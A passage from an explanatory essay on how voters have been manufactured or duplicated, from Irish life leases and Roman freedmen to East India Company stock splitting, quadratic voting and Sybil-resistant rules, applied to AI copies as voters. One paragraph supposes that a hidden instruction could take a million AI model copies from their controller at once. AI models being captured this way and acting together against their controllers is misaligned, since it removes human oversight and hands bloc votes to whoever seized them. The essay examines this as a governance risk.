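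In 1869, Members of Parliament were still complaining about votes created through £10 life interests. The practice faded only after 1884, when most householders gained the county vote and a few dozen created votes no longer made much difference.

### Ireland and the Clare election

Irish landlords had a simpler method, which was to grant leases that lasted for someone's lifetime. Such a lease counted as a freehold, so it could make a tenant a forty-shilling freeholder with the right to vote. The farm had to be worth forty shillings a year more than the rent, but landlords often inflated the valuation. Catholics in Ireland regained the vote in 1793, which gave landlords many more tenants they could turn into voters.

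County Clare, in the west of Ireland, had 448 voters at the election of 1768, only 57 of them forty-shilling freeholders, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Clare*. In 1828 more than 3,000 people voted there. Some of the rise came from population growth and the return of Catholic voters, not from vote-making.

These voters were also less fictitious than the Scottish ones, because they lived on the land, farmed it and depended on it. But they voted in public, and their landlords could evict them for disobeying, so for decades most voted as their landlords wished.

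In 1828 William Vesey Fitzgerald, an MP for Clare, joined the cabinet and, under the rules of the time, had to stand for re-election. He was one of the better Irish landlords and on good terms with Catholics. His opponent was Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic lawyer who led the campaign for *Catholic emancipation*, which would let Catholics sit in Parliament. O'Connell could legally stand for election but could not take his seat.

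O'Connell won by 2,057 votes to 982. Fitzgerald wrote to the home secretary, Robert Peel, that he had "polled all the gentry and all the fifty-pound freeholders". The Peel Web, an edited collection of documents from the period, points out that many tenants had deserted their landlords.

Not all tenants defied their landlords. *An Incident from the Clare Election July 1828*, a local story in the National Folklore Collection, tells of a landlord named Arthur who threatened to evict any tenant who went to vote. A priest visited each of them, but only three agreed to go.

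Clare showed landlords that created voters may stop obeying, but the tenants had not necessarily become independent. According to the Peel Web, the election showed that the Catholic Church and O'Connell's Catholic Association had gained effective control of the peasantry, which would mean the tenants had exchanged one controller for another. Yet they risked their farms for a cause that mattered to them, and neither the Church nor the Association could evict anyone who voted for Fitzgerald. Organisation probably mattered because it made revolt safer. A landlord could easily evict three tenants, but if he evicted most of them he would lose his rent.

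Human voters, then, can defect together when someone organises them. Copies of an AI model could do so without an organiser, because they tend to fail together. One hidden instruction could take a million copies from their controller within hours. This wouldn't protect everyone else, because whoever captured the copies would then have a million votes.

### What the higher threshold cost

The government conceded emancipation and took away the tenants' votes. On 10 March 1829 Peel brought in two bills together, one admitting Catholics to Parliament and the other raising the property qualification for voting in Irish counties from forty shillings to £10. According to Barr's *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*, the new qualification cut the county electorate by about five-sixths, from some 216,000 to perhaps 37,000.

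A £10 threshold made fictitious voters more expensive, since each new one needed an interest in land worth five times as much. But a landlord could spread that cost over a large estate, while a small farmer had to meet it alone. A farmer whose land was worth £5 a year lost his vote even if no landlord had ever told him how to use it. Nobody had tried to work out which of the 216,000 voters were voting freely.

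The timing also suggests that the Act was not simply a measure against fraud. Parliament had tolerated the forty-shilling voters while they obeyed their landlords, and took away their vote within a year of their most famous defiance. Barr says the Act was meant to limit Catholic political power. In 1832 O'Connell reminded English Catholic MPs that they owed their seats to these freeholders, who had by then lost the vote.

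The higher threshold didn't produce a reliable electoral roll. People still disagreed about what a farm was worth, and judges often settled these disputes along party lines. Landlords also granted fewer leases, partly for political reasons, so the number of voters probably fell between 1832 and 1850 even though the population grew for most of that time. In one election in County Meath, only 250 people voted.

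Parliament adopted a better rule in 1850, giving the county vote to anyone who occupied property with a taxable value of at least £12. Officials already assessed that value for local taxes, so nobody had to value the land separately for elections. Tenants also no longer needed a long lease from their landlord to qualify. The change added 135,245 voters to the county rolls.

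## Creating citizens and members before an election

Landlords needed land to create voters, but a Roman slave owner could create one by freeing a slave, and many English town councils could create one by writing a name in a book. In both places, the people who could create voters often cared a great deal about how those voters would vote.

### Freed slaves and the Roman tribes

When a Roman owner formally freed a male slave, the man became a citizen and could vote. The owner could do this in a ceremony before a magistrate, through the census or in a will. The former owner became the freedman's *patron*, and the freedman owed him respect and often some unpaid work. Many patrons also expected political support.

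Historians have usually treated freedmen as controlled by their patrons, with no political interests of their own. López Barja de Quiroga objects in *On Freedmen and Citizenship* that this view neglects what former slaves did as members of the Roman community. It's also unlikely that many owners freed slaves purely for their votes, because slaves were valuable, but an owner who freed them for other reasons also gained their votes.

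Romans passed most of their laws by voting in *tribes*, which were electoral districts. From 241 BC there were 35, four for the city and 31 for the countryside. Each tribe had one vote, decided by a majority of the members who turned up, so a proposal needed 18 tribes to pass. Officials called *censors* registered the citizens every few years and assigned each man to a tribe. They put most freedmen in the four city tribes.

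Suppose 2,000 freeborn men vote in each city tribe and 500 in each country tribe, and a bloc of freedmen votes against all of them.

| Freedmen voting | Tribes they win if confined to the four city tribes | Tribes they win if spread evenly over all 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 35 |

Spread evenly, 20,000 freedmen come to about 571 in each tribe, which is enough to win every country tribe and pass any law. Confined to the city, they win four tribes and lose the vote, and so would a million. The smallest bloc actually does better when confined, because it is too thin elsewhere to win anything. (Real freeborn voters disagreed with each other, so even 286 extra votes in a country tribe could have decided a close contest.)

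Recent estimates put freedmen at perhaps a tenth of the city of Rome's population, though historians once thought they outnumbered freeborn citizens there. As the example shows, even a fairly small group could be powerful in country tribes whose members mostly lived too far away to vote.

Politicians fought over the arrangement for more than two centuries. In 312 BC the censor Appius Claudius began to spread poor citizens through all the tribes. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation) calls these people "the dregs of the populace" and accuses him of corrupting the assemblies. The censors of 304 BC moved them back to the city tribes. Modern historians doubt that freedmen were the main target at that stage. The first restriction clearly aimed at freedmen dates from between 230 and 220 BC, and it exempted those who had a son over five or a sizeable farm.

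In 169 BC the censor Tiberius Gracchus wanted to remove freedmen from the tribes. His colleague, Gaius Claudius, replied that a censor could move a man from one tribe to another, but that removing him from all 35 would take away his citizenship and his liberty, which only the people could do. They compromised by putting all freedmen in a single city tribe, picked by lot. The freedmen kept the right to vote, but together they could win at most one of the 35 tribes.

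By 88 BC freedmen were again limited to four tribes. A tribune (an elected official who could propose laws) named Sulpicius tried to end this limit with a law that put each freedman in his patron's tribe. This would have given freedmen's votes more weight, but it would also have helped patrons from the countryside by adding their freedmen's votes to their own tribes. Sulpicius probably wanted these patrons' support for another law, which took a profitable military command away from the consul Sulla. Sulla marched his army into Rome and had the laws annulled.

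Confining freedmen to the city tribes weakened the votes even of those who voted independently of their patrons. In the example with 20,000 freedmen, each city tribe has 7,000 voters and each country tribe has 500, so a country vote weighs 14 times as much. The freeborn poor in the city tribes had no patron to obey, but their votes counted just as little because they shared their tribes with everyone the censors wanted to contain.

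### A quota on freeing slaves by will

Under Augustus, the first emperor, the law began to limit how many slaves an owner could free. The *Lex Fufia Caninia* of 2 BC set a sliding quota, which the jurist Gaius later explained in his textbook (*Gai Institutiones*, trans. Poste 1904).

| Slaves owned | Share the owner could free by will |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | all |
| 3 to 10 | half |
| 11 to 30 | a third |
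| 31 to 100 | a quarter |
| 101 to 500 | a fifth |
| over 500 | 100 slaves at most |

An owner of 100 slaves could free 25 of them by will, and an owner of 5,000 could free no more than an owner of 500. If a will listed too many slaves in order, a court could free those at the top until it reached the limit. Some owners tried to evade the law by writing too many names in a circle, but then none of the slaves went free, because nobody could tell who came first.

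The quota applied only to slaves freed by will. While he was alive, an owner could free all his slaves if no other rule prevented it. The scale let owners with fewer slaves free a larger share of them. One man with 500 slaves could free 100, but fifty men with ten each could free 250 between them. In theory, an owner could therefore have more than doubled his quota by first dividing his slaves among friends.

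The law was probably not meant to stop people from manufacturing voters, since it set no limit on how many slaves an owner could free while alive, and popular votes mattered much less under Augustus. Historians disagree about its purpose. An older view is that Augustus wanted fewer citizens of foreign descent. Another is that the law protected heirs from owners who freed slaves in their wills to look generous at the heirs' expense. Others see it as part of his wider moral reforms, which were meant to make citizenship a reward for suitable people.

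The restriction to wills fits the second view best, since an owner who freed a slave during his lifetime bore the loss himself. The *Lex Aelia Sentia*, which *Lex Fufia Caninia and Lex Aelia Sentia* dates to AD 4, supports the third view. Under that law, a slave normally had to be at least thirty to become a citizen when freed. A younger one could qualify if a council accepted the reason for freeing him, for instance that he was the owner's son. Slaves whose owners had branded or chained them as punishment could never become citizens. Eligibility under these rules depended, at least officially, on the individual slave, whereas the quota limited only how many could be freed.

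### Durham, 1761

In many English boroughs, the right to vote for members of Parliament belonged to the *freemen*, members of the town who had the right to trade there. Most men qualified by being a freeman's son or by serving an apprenticeship, usually of seven years, but the *corporation* (the town's governing body) could also grant the status as a gift. A man who received it this way was an *honorary freeman*, and he might live a hundred miles away and never have sold anything in the town.

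According to Durham University's archives, Durham's freemen normally qualified through the trade guilds, but honorary freemen did not have to. In 1728 the corporation passed a bylaw that tightened admissions and required the mayor and aldermen to approve every new freeman. Victoria County History's *The city of Durham* (1928) treats this mainly as a way to protect local trades from outsiders. Durham City Freemen, the freemen's own organisation, describes it as an attempt to stop people from creating freemen to swing elections. The rule worked for a while. When Robert Green claimed his freedom in 1757 without meeting the requirements, the court of King's Bench ruled against him.

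At the general election in spring 1761, 1,050 men voted for Durham's two MPs. According to *The poll at the election of members to serve in Parliament*, the printed record of the votes, John Tempest received 705, Henry Lambton 546 and Ralph Gowland 526, so Gowland missed a seat by 20 votes. Lambton then died suddenly, and Gowland stood for the vacancy against a general also named Lambton.

The corporation, which favoured Gowland, repealed its bylaw and admitted 215 new freemen. Most of them lived outside Durham, and the corporation admitted them after the election had been officially ordered, according to *Freemen (Admission) Act 1763*. Gowland won by 23 votes. If all 215 voted for him, he would have lost by 192 without them.

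Gowland lost the seat after General Lambton's side petitioned Parliament, and a cheering procession brought the general into the city. Members of the corporation fell out, lawsuits removed the mayor and four aldermen, and the corporation soon had too few aldermen to hold a valid election. Durham held no municipal elections between 1770 and 1780, when the bishop issued a new charter.

The bylaw failed because the people it restrained could repeal it. A corporation that wanted 215 votes quickly could hold a meeting to repeal the bylaw and then admit the new voters.

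### The twelve-month rule

Parliament took the decision away from the corporations with *An act to prevent occasional freemen from voting at elections of members*, which took effect in May 1763. A man who could vote only as a freeman now had to have been one for twelve months before the first day of the election. If he voted too soon, his vote was void and he owed £100 to anyone who sued him for it, which gave the losing side a good reason to look for offenders.

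The Act exempted men who had a right to their freedom by birth, marriage or apprenticeship. A corporation could not easily add to their number in time for a by-election, but it could falsify dates. Victoria County History's *The borough of Bedford* (1912) records that in 1698 the town had found people forging or backdating apprenticeship papers. The Act set a fine of £500 for backdating an admission. It also let a candidate or his agent inspect the admission books for a shilling, and officials who refused to show them could be fined £100.

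These were much better tools than the oath Scottish voters had to take about whether their titles were "fictitious". They depended only on when the corporation had admitted a man, which his opponents could check in a book, and not on why it had admitted him or what he had promised in return. London and Norwich were exempt from the whole Act.

The rule dealt well with cases like Durham's. Nobody had expected Henry Lambton to die, so a corporation that started creating freemen after his death would have been far too late. But the law required a general election at least every seven years, so corporations could plan for one and create freemen well in advance.

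The borough of Bedford created new voters well before an election. The fourth Duke of Bedford had great influence there and became the borough's *recorder*, or senior judge, in 1767. In 1769 his opponents won a contest for mayor, reportedly after refusing bribes of many thousands of pounds. That year, according to *How Bedfordshire Voted, 1735-1784*, the borough created many freemen from out of town to break the duke's influence. By the next general election, in 1774, the new freemen had long since completed the waiting period.

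The Duke's family learned from this. Bedfordshire Archives' *Recorders of the Borough of Bedford* lists Sir Robert Bernard as recorder from the fourth Duke's death in 1771 until his own in 1789, when the fifth Duke took over. That year the fifth Duke oversaw the creation of 220 freemen, who could vote by the general election of June 1790. ECPPEC's *June 1790* counts 1,148 voters in that election, so the new freemen could have made up nearly a fifth of them. The Duke's side won, and the loser petitioned. In 1791 the borough created another 129 freemen to strengthen the Duke's position, and Parliament rejected the petition in 1792.

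These votes were also cheap, because a corporation could waive its fee for a man whose vote it wanted. In 1705 Bedford had charged a haberdasher and a watchmaker £100 each for the freedom to trade there.

### Waiting periods, quotas and fixed shares

The Durham Act made new voters wait before they could vote. The Roman quota limited how many slaves an owner could free by will, and the tribes limited freedmen's combined voting power, however many there were. The difference between these defences is easy to see when a controller can create voters very quickly.

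Suppose a town has 1,000 ordinary voters, and a controller can create 10,000 obedient ones in a day. The table shows the share of the vote the created voters could hold under each rule. The quota is yearly, unlike the Roman one. The fixed share is four votes in 35, the same as the freedmen's.

| Rule | After six months | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91% | 91% | 91% |
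| Twelve-month wait | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Quota of 50 new voters a year | 2% | 9% | 33% |
| Fixed share for the group | 11% | 11% | 11% |

The waiting period gives complete protection for a year and then none. The quota is stricter than the fixed share for about two and a half years, but the created voters keep accumulating and reach half the vote after twenty years. Only the fixed share limits their weight indefinitely, though it gives them some weight from the start.

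A waiting period before new voters can vote does little when waiting is easy. Bedford's out-of-town freemen could wait at home, and stored copies of an AI model could wait just as easily. A limit on new voters per controller doesn't have this weakness, but someone has to count each controller's voters, and a controller who can pose as fifty people may get fifty quotas. Giving a group a fixed share of the vote requires officials who can tell who belongs to it. Roman censors could usually identify freedmen, because freeing a slave was a formal act with witnesses.

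The waiting period did the least harm to honest people. A watchmaker who paid to become a freeman of Bedford so that he could trade there might miss one election, but after that he could vote like anyone else. The Roman quota did far more harm because it limited how many slaves could be freed. A slave who came 101st in his owner's will stayed a slave, whether or not he had intended to vote. A quota on AI voters could limit how many gained a vote each year without limiting how many could exist or what other protections they had, though those left waiting might still have a fair complaint.

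A fixed share is permanently unfair to everyone in the group. It also still gives people a reason to create more voters, since whoever controls most of the group controls its whole share. If AI voters together had four of 35 votes, a firm with a million copies could take all four, and its copies would always outvote a digital mind with views of its own.

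## Vote caps, split shareholdings and the mathematics of duplicates

Shareholders in trading companies also multiplied their votes by splitting what they owned. This was easier for them than for landowners, because dividing a farm took a lawyer and title deeds, while a clerk could divide a shareholding by moving stock from one name to another in the company's books.

### The East India Company

The East India Company began as a trading firm, but by the late 1760s it was collecting Bengal's taxes. Its shareholders met in the General Court, which *The 'Little Parliament'* (Bowen, 1991) calls the Company's ultimate sovereign body. They elected the directors every April. Anyone with at least £500 of stock had exactly one vote, however much they owned.

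A large holding in a single name therefore wasted votes. A man with £10,000 of stock had one vote, but if he transferred the stock to twenty friends in lots of £500, his side had twenty. The friends returned the stock after the election.

Winning a Company election could be worth far more than the dividends. Robert Clive, who had won control of Bengal for the Company, received about £27,000 a year from land there, and unfriendly directors could stop the payments. The historian Thomas Macaulay wrote in his 1840 essay on Clive that Clive spent £100,000 on stock and divided it among nominal owners he trusted, whom he brought to every debate and ballot. At face value, £100,000 would have bought enough stock for 200 votes, though the stock usually traded for more. Clive's opponents also split stock, and they won the 1763 election and stopped his payments.

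In 1767 Parliament ruled that stock carried a vote only after its owner had held it for six months. Anyone who wanted extra votes in April now had to create them by October. This was a heavier burden than the wait for Bedford's out-of-town freemen, because it tied up money in stock that might lose value. Laurence Sulivan, Clive's great rival, and his allies borrowed heavily to hold enough split stock for the 1769 election. Sulivan won back his place as a director, but within weeks news of war in southern India caused the share price to fall sharply, and he lost his fortune.

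Other shareholders kept splitting their stock. In the Regulating Act of 1773, Parliament admitted that the six-month rule had not done enough to stop collusive transfers. It doubled the waiting period to twelve months and the minimum holding for a vote to £1,000. It also gave larger shareholders up to four votes in their own names, which reduced what they could gain by putting stock in other people's names.

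| Stock owned | Before 1773, in one name | Before 1773, split | After 1773, in one name | After 1773, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| £1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| £3,000 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| £6,000 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| £10,000 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

Before the Act, a man with £10,000 of stock could gain 19 votes by splitting it. Afterwards he could gain only six, and he had to trust his friends with the stock for a year. Splitting still gained votes because the new scale, which Bowen calls proportional, gave only twice the votes for three times the stock.

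An earlier Company rule came closer. *The Government of India* describes a charter from before 1694 that gave each subscriber one vote per £1,000, up to ten, and let nobody subscribe more than £10,000. A subscriber who stayed within that limit had the same number of votes however he divided his stock.

The 1773 Act took the vote from 1,246 smaller shareholders, when the Company had 2,826 stock accounts. Most of these shareholders had presumably never lent their names to anyone. Parliament hoped that wealthier voters would look after the Company because they had more money in it. Edmund Burke attacked this reasoning in a House of Commons committee report of 1783. He argued that a man who bought stock to gain influence in India would think about politics first, and that the more corrupt his plans were, the less he would care what the stock cost him.

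### The Second Bank of the United States

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 to hold the federal government's money and issue banknotes. Private shareholders elected twenty of its 25 directors, on a voting scale that went back to Alexander Hamilton's 1790 plan for the first such bank. *The First and Second Banks of the United States* (Holdsworth and Dewey, 1910) records that Hamilton objected to one vote per share because it could let a few people monopolise a bank's power and benefits. He also thought that one vote per shareholder gave large investors too little weight. As a compromise, he proposed letting votes rise with shares, but more and more slowly.

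The 1816 charter, the U.S. Congress's *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States*, gave one vote for the first one or two shares. After that, a shareholder gained another vote for every two shares up to 10, every four up to 30, every six up to 60, every eight up to 100, and every ten beyond that. No shareholder could have more than 30 votes.

| Shares | Votes in one name | Votes with each share in its own name |
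|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 15 | 60 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 1,172 | 30 | 1,172 |

The last row is a real case. George Williams of Baltimore took 1,172 shares in 1,172 names, claiming to act as attorney for the owners, but he owned all the shares himself. Other subscribers put between one and twenty shares in each name. According to Holdsworth and Dewey, Baltimore's investors held a seventh of the shares and a quarter of the votes, while Philadelphia's held nearly a third of the shares and only two-ninths of the votes. A share held in Baltimore therefore carried about 2.6 times as many votes as one held in Philadelphia.

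Under the charter, shares carried a vote only after three months, but this rule did not apply until after the first election, so whoever had signed up the most names chose the first directors. The charter gave investors another reason to use false names. If they together asked for more stock than the Bank had to sell, officials had to cut the largest subscriptions first.

The election judges could easily have noticed that one attorney was acting for 1,172 people, but the charter gave them no way to stop him, and speculators took control of the Bank. The magazine *Financial History* (2018) describes how officers of the Baltimore branch lent themselves money against their own stock, lied to the local directors and falsified the books. The fraud cost the Bank over $1.4 million. One of the men responsible was a director called George Williams, presumably the same man as the attorney. Another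 was the branch's cashier, James McCulloch, the McCulloch of *McCulloch v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case about the state's attempt to tax the Bank.

In March 1819 the U.S. Congress tightened the rules for the Bank's elections. Anyone who offered more than 30 votes, counting his own and those he cast for others, had to swear that he had no direct or indirect interest in the other people's shares and that, as far as he knew, they really belonged to the people named. Election judges could demand the same oath from any other voter. A *proxy*, who voted for an absent shareholder, also needed a witnessed document with the shareholder's own oath.

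This is an early *attribution rule*, which counts shares held in several names as belonging to their real owner. Holdsworth and Dewey say that the new law made it impossible for shareholders to cast more votes than they were entitled to, but that seems to overstate its effect. Williams could have divided his 1,172 votes among forty attorneys, none with more than 30, and hoped that no judge would ask any of them to swear. He would still have needed 1,172 owners' oaths, though. The oath was also better than the one Scottish landowners had adapted to, because it covered who had an interest in the shares. A Scottish voter really did own his life title, whereas Williams's nominees owned nothing.

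The number of recorded shareholders fell from 31,349 in 1817 to 2,720 in 1820. Holdsworth and Dewey treat the 1817 figure as a sign of speculation, and some of the people it counts were probably never investors.

Maryland tried several remedies in its own banks. Maryland State Archives' *The Laws of Maryland from the End of the Year 1799* includes an 1812 bank charter with the same sliding scale, a maximum of 50 votes and a four-month wait. The state also adopted an owner's oath much like the federal one, made each proxy valid for a single election, and barred bank officers, clerks and directors from receiving proxies. Another charter, in Maryland State Archives' *Laws of Maryland* for the session of December 1817, dropped the scale and gave one vote per share, which would have given Williams 1,172 votes without any invented shareholders.

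### Why only proportional votes are safe

Let *v*(*s*) be the number of votes that a stake of size *s* carries when held in one name. Someone who owns *s* + *t* can hold it all in one name and have *v*(*s* + *t*) votes, or split it into *s* and *t* under two names and have *v*(*s*) + *v*(*t*).

Splitting never pays if, for every *s* and *t*,

*v*(*s* + *t*) ≥ *v*(*s*) + *v*(*t*)

Merging two stakes into one name never pays if

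*v*(*s* + *t*) ≤ *v*(*s*) + *v*(*t*)

If neither splitting nor merging a stake ever gains votes, a stake must carry as many votes as its parts combined. Two shares must then carry exactly twice the votes of one share, and three shares three times as many. Likewise, two half-shares must together carry the votes of one whole share. As long as a bigger stake never carries fewer votes, the only possible rule is the proportional one, *v*(*s*) = *cs*, where *c* is a fixed number of votes per unit.

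The East India Company's £500 qualification rewarded both splitting and combining stock. A shareholder with £10,000 could gain votes by splitting it among several names, while two cousins with £250 each had no vote until they put their stock in one name. Scottish families similarly bought small pieces of superiority and combined them into a vote.

Sweden's unlimited tax votes passed both tests. An ironworks with 10,000 votes had no reason to pose as a hundred smaller taxpayers, because it would still have had 10,000 votes. The vote limits of 1900 gave it a reason. Any rule that gives small holders extra weight also rewards a large holder for posing as many small ones, so someone has to check who owns what. A rule without that extra weight needs no such checks, but it lets whoever has 51 per cent of the stake decide everything.

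One person, one vote is at the opposite extreme from proportionality. A voter's stake makes no difference, so *v*(*s*) is always 1, and anyone who can register under *k* names has *k* votes. The rule works only if officials can tell when two names belong to the same person.

The argument assumes that extra names are free and that the people behind them vote as they are told. If each name costs something, splitting is worthwhile only when the extra votes are worth more than the names cost. The designers of some online voting systems have therefore hoped that fees would be a good substitute for identity checks.

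### Quadratic voting

In *quadratic voting*, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. People can cast more votes on the issues they care about most, but each additional vote takes more credits than the last. A budget of *B* credits is enough for √*B* votes on a single issue.

Now suppose someone spreads the same budget over *k* names. Each name has *B*/*k* credits, which buy √(*B*/*k*) votes, and the total is

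*k* × √(*B*/*k*) = √(*kB*)

A person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes under one name, 20 if she splits the credits evenly among four names, and 100 if she splits them evenly among a hundred.

The effect is even larger when the votes are donations. Gitcoin, a website that raises money for open-source software, has used a related formula to distribute funds from sponsors. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the result to get the project's total funding. A single donation of £100 gives a total of £100, so the sponsors add nothing. If the same donor gives £1 under each of a hundred names, the square roots add up to 100, the total becomes £10,000, and the sponsors would have to add £9,900. In real funding rounds the sponsors' money is fixed, so the cheat would get less, but it would come out of honest projects' shares. *New Online Communities* (2023)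 identifies Gitcoin's rounds as open to this kind of attack. Gitcoin later built Passport, a system that collects evidence that each donor is a different person.

Checking identities doesn't stop real people from working together. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about one project and have *T* tokens to spend. Voting separately, each gives her own project √*T* votes. If both split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √(*T*/2), or about 1.41 times as many votes. By the same arithmetic, a hundred real people with one account each could get ten times as many votes for each of their hundred projects by splitting their tokens equally among them.

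Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, examined whether fees could make splitting unprofitable. They studied *DAOs*, online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. The tokens sit in accounts called wallets, which anyone can create, and nobody checks who owns them. Suppose each extra wallet costs *c* tokens in fees and holds *x* tokens. Under quadratic voting, the attacker's votes per token spent are

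√*x* / (*x* + *c*)

The number of votes per token spent is highest when *x* = *c*, where it equals 1/(2√*c*). An attacker therefore does best by putting as many tokens in each wallet as the fee for that wallet, so half the budget goes on fees. With a fee of one token and a budget of 10,000, an attacker can fill 5,000 wallets with one token each and cast 5,000 votes. An honest voter who kept the 10,000 tokens in one wallet would have 100 votes.

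With a fixed fee per wallet, an attacker who doubles their budget still doubles their votes, which is the proportional power that quadratic voting was supposed to prevent. Raising the fee makes the attack more expensive, but a fee four times as high only halves the attacker's votes. Bennett and colleagues prove that an attacker's votes grow in proportion to their budget under any rule that gives larger holders more votes but at a falling rate, whether it uses square roots, logarithms or something steeper. Such rules still reduce the voting power of honest large holders, but attackers avoid the reduction by splitting their money across wallets.

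They then replayed ten past votes from each of five DAOs to estimate what an attack would have cost. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, matching all the votes cast would have taken an average of $302.6 million of tokens under one token, one vote, but $74,900 under quadratic voting with the tokens split across wallets. The same $74,900 in a single wallet would have provided less than half a per cent of the votes needed.

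These simulations assume that the other voters would have behaved as they did. A real attack might have brought out more opposition, and some large holders would surely have split their own tokens. Neither seems likely to close a gap of four thousand to one.

A fee that rose with each additional wallet could work only if someone knew which wallets belonged to the same person, which again requires an identity check. Bennett and colleagues suggest making each proposal pass two votes, one quadratic and one proportional. An attacker who flooded the quadratic vote with extra wallets would still have to buy enough tokens at full price to win the proportional one. This protects the organisation's money but also gives the largest holders back the veto that quadratic voting was meant to weaken.

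### Testing identities without an authority

Douceur's 2002 paper on Sybil attacks explains why participants in an open network can't easily check for duplicate identities themselves. In his model, no central authority vouches for anyone, and participants know each other only through messages, which reveal only what their senders choose to include. A participant can still set a newcomer a test that uses up a limited resource, such as computing power, storage or bandwidth.

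Suppose a network tests each newcomer with a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a full minute to solve. If the network tests all newcomers in the same minute, one laptop can pass as only one of them. If it tests them at different times, the laptop can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of newcomers.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If a network accepts anyone whom three existing members recommend, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to recommend as many more as he likes.

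Testing everyone at the same moment works well on humans because they can't be in two places at once. A town could count its voters by having them all stand in the square at noon. The equivalent test for AI instances would measure how much hardware was running, not how many minds or controllers were behind it. A firm with half the world's chips could pass half of any such tests. Bitcoin explicitly gives participants influence in proportion to their computing power, so they gain nothing by splitting it among several identities, just as Sweden's ironworks would have gained nothing from extra names.

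Unlike open networks, states have civil registers. *Personhood credentials* are an attempt to provide something similar online, with digital proofs that the holder is one real human.

### Voting rules that ignore duplicates

Another approach is to accept that duplicates will get in and look for a voting rule that gives them no influence. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, works out what such rules look like. It assumes that extra votes cost nothing and that the rule, which may use chance, treats all ballots alike and all candidates alike. It then requires that no voter ever gain by casting extra votes or by staying at home.

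With two candidates, A and B, the consequences take only a few lines to work out. Suppose each already has at least one vote.

1. If another vote for A raised A's chance of winning, one of A's supporters would gain by casting it under a false name. So it must not raise A's chance.
2. If another vote for A lowered A's chance, the person who cast it would do better to stay at home. So it must not lower A's chance either.
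3. A's chance therefore stays the same however many votes A gets, and the same is true for B.
4. When the score is one vote each, the rule must treat both candidates alike, so each has a chance of one half. By step 3, each has a chance of one half at every other score too.

If 399 residents vote for A and one votes for B, the winner has to be decided by a coin toss. A is certain to win only if every resident votes for A. With more candidates, Conitzer showed that the rule can do little better than pick two at random, elect one if every voter prefers it to the other, and otherwise toss a coin between them. The rule can also pick any candidate at random without using the ballots.

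Wagman and Conitzer's work on costly voting drops the assumption that extra votes are free. If winning is worth 1 to a voter and each extra vote costs *c*, then each extra vote can raise a candidate's chance of winning by up to *c* without making duplicates profitable. The best rule for two candidates starts the leader's chance at one half and adds *c* for each vote of the lead, up to a maximum of 1.

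The mayoral election with 400 voters shows how much this depends on the price of a recruit. The developer stood to make £100,000, and human recruits cost £2,000 each, so *c* is 0.02. A candidate with a lead of 20 votes would win 90 per cent of the time, and a lead of 25 would make victory certain. If copies cost £1 each, *c* falls to 0.00001. A lead of 20 would then give a 50.02 per cent chance of winning, and certainty would require a lead of 50,000, which 400 voters could not produce.

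In a large electorate even a narrow percentage lead is a lot of votes, so for any fixed cost the rule becomes very likely to elect the majority's choice as the number of voters grows. But this version assumes that each cheat pays for his own duplicates. If ten developers who would each make £100,000 share the cost, one more £2,000 recruit brings the group £20,000. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists groups like this, but it often fails to elect the majority's choice, however large the electorate is.

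The rule also has to deter the person who has the most to gain and can get copies most cheaply. An official choosing *c* would have to guess both that gain and that price, and if copies got cheaper between elections, a rule that had been safe would become profitable to cheat.

### Tolerating a known share of fakes

Officials who can't keep out every false voter may still be able to limit how many get in. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) shows how a voting rule can make use of such a limit by requiring more than a simple majority to change the status quo.

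Let σ be the share of the voters who are fake. The worst case for the real voters is that every fake votes for a proposal they don't want. If exactly half of the real voters support it as well, its share of the total vote is

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

So if a proposal needs more than (1 + σ)/2 of the vote to pass, the fakes cannot push it through when most real voters oppose it. However, this higher threshold also makes it easier for the fakes to block change.

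| Share of fakes | Share of all votes needed to pass | Share of real voters needed if every fake votes no |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 50% | over 50% |
| 5% | over 52.5% | over 55.3% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61.1% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 92.9% |
| One third | over 66.7% | cannot pass |

Once a third of the voters are fake, the real voters can no longer change anything the fakes oppose, even if they all agree.

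This simple version assumes that everyone votes. If some real voters don't, the fakes count for more, because their controller can use every fake vote. If 100 of the 1,000 names on a register are fake and only 180 of the 900 real voters take part, the controller casts 36 per cent of the votes and can block every proposal.

The method also needs a status quo that people can live with while they disagree. It therefore suits a proposed change in the law but not an election for an open seat, where one of the two candidates has to win and neither has a better claim to be the default.

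Most of all, someone has to know σ, or at least be sure that it stays below a certain level. For human voters, auditing a sample of the register could give an estimate that stays roughly right for years. A controller of AI copies could make that estimate useless in an afternoon. A quota on new voters would slow this. Under the earlier example's limit of 50 created voters a year, a 55 per cent threshold would still protect the town's residents after two years, but after ten years the controller could veto anything.

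## Companies on the electoral roll

Shareholders gained votes by splitting their stock among friends. Where companies can vote in public elections, an owner can similarly gain votes by splitting a business into several companies. Splitting gains nothing if votes are proportional to company size, as they once were in Sweden, but most other systems have given each company a fixed number of votes or a number that rises more slowly than its size.

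A company needs a person to vote on its behalf. Lawmakers have to decide how many votes a company gets, whether one person may cast votes for several companies, and whether companies with the same owner count separately. Officials can stop one person from voting twice by checking names at the polling station. Finding out which companies share an owner takes much more work, and most lawmakers haven't required it.

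### London, Belfast, Sydney and Hong Kong

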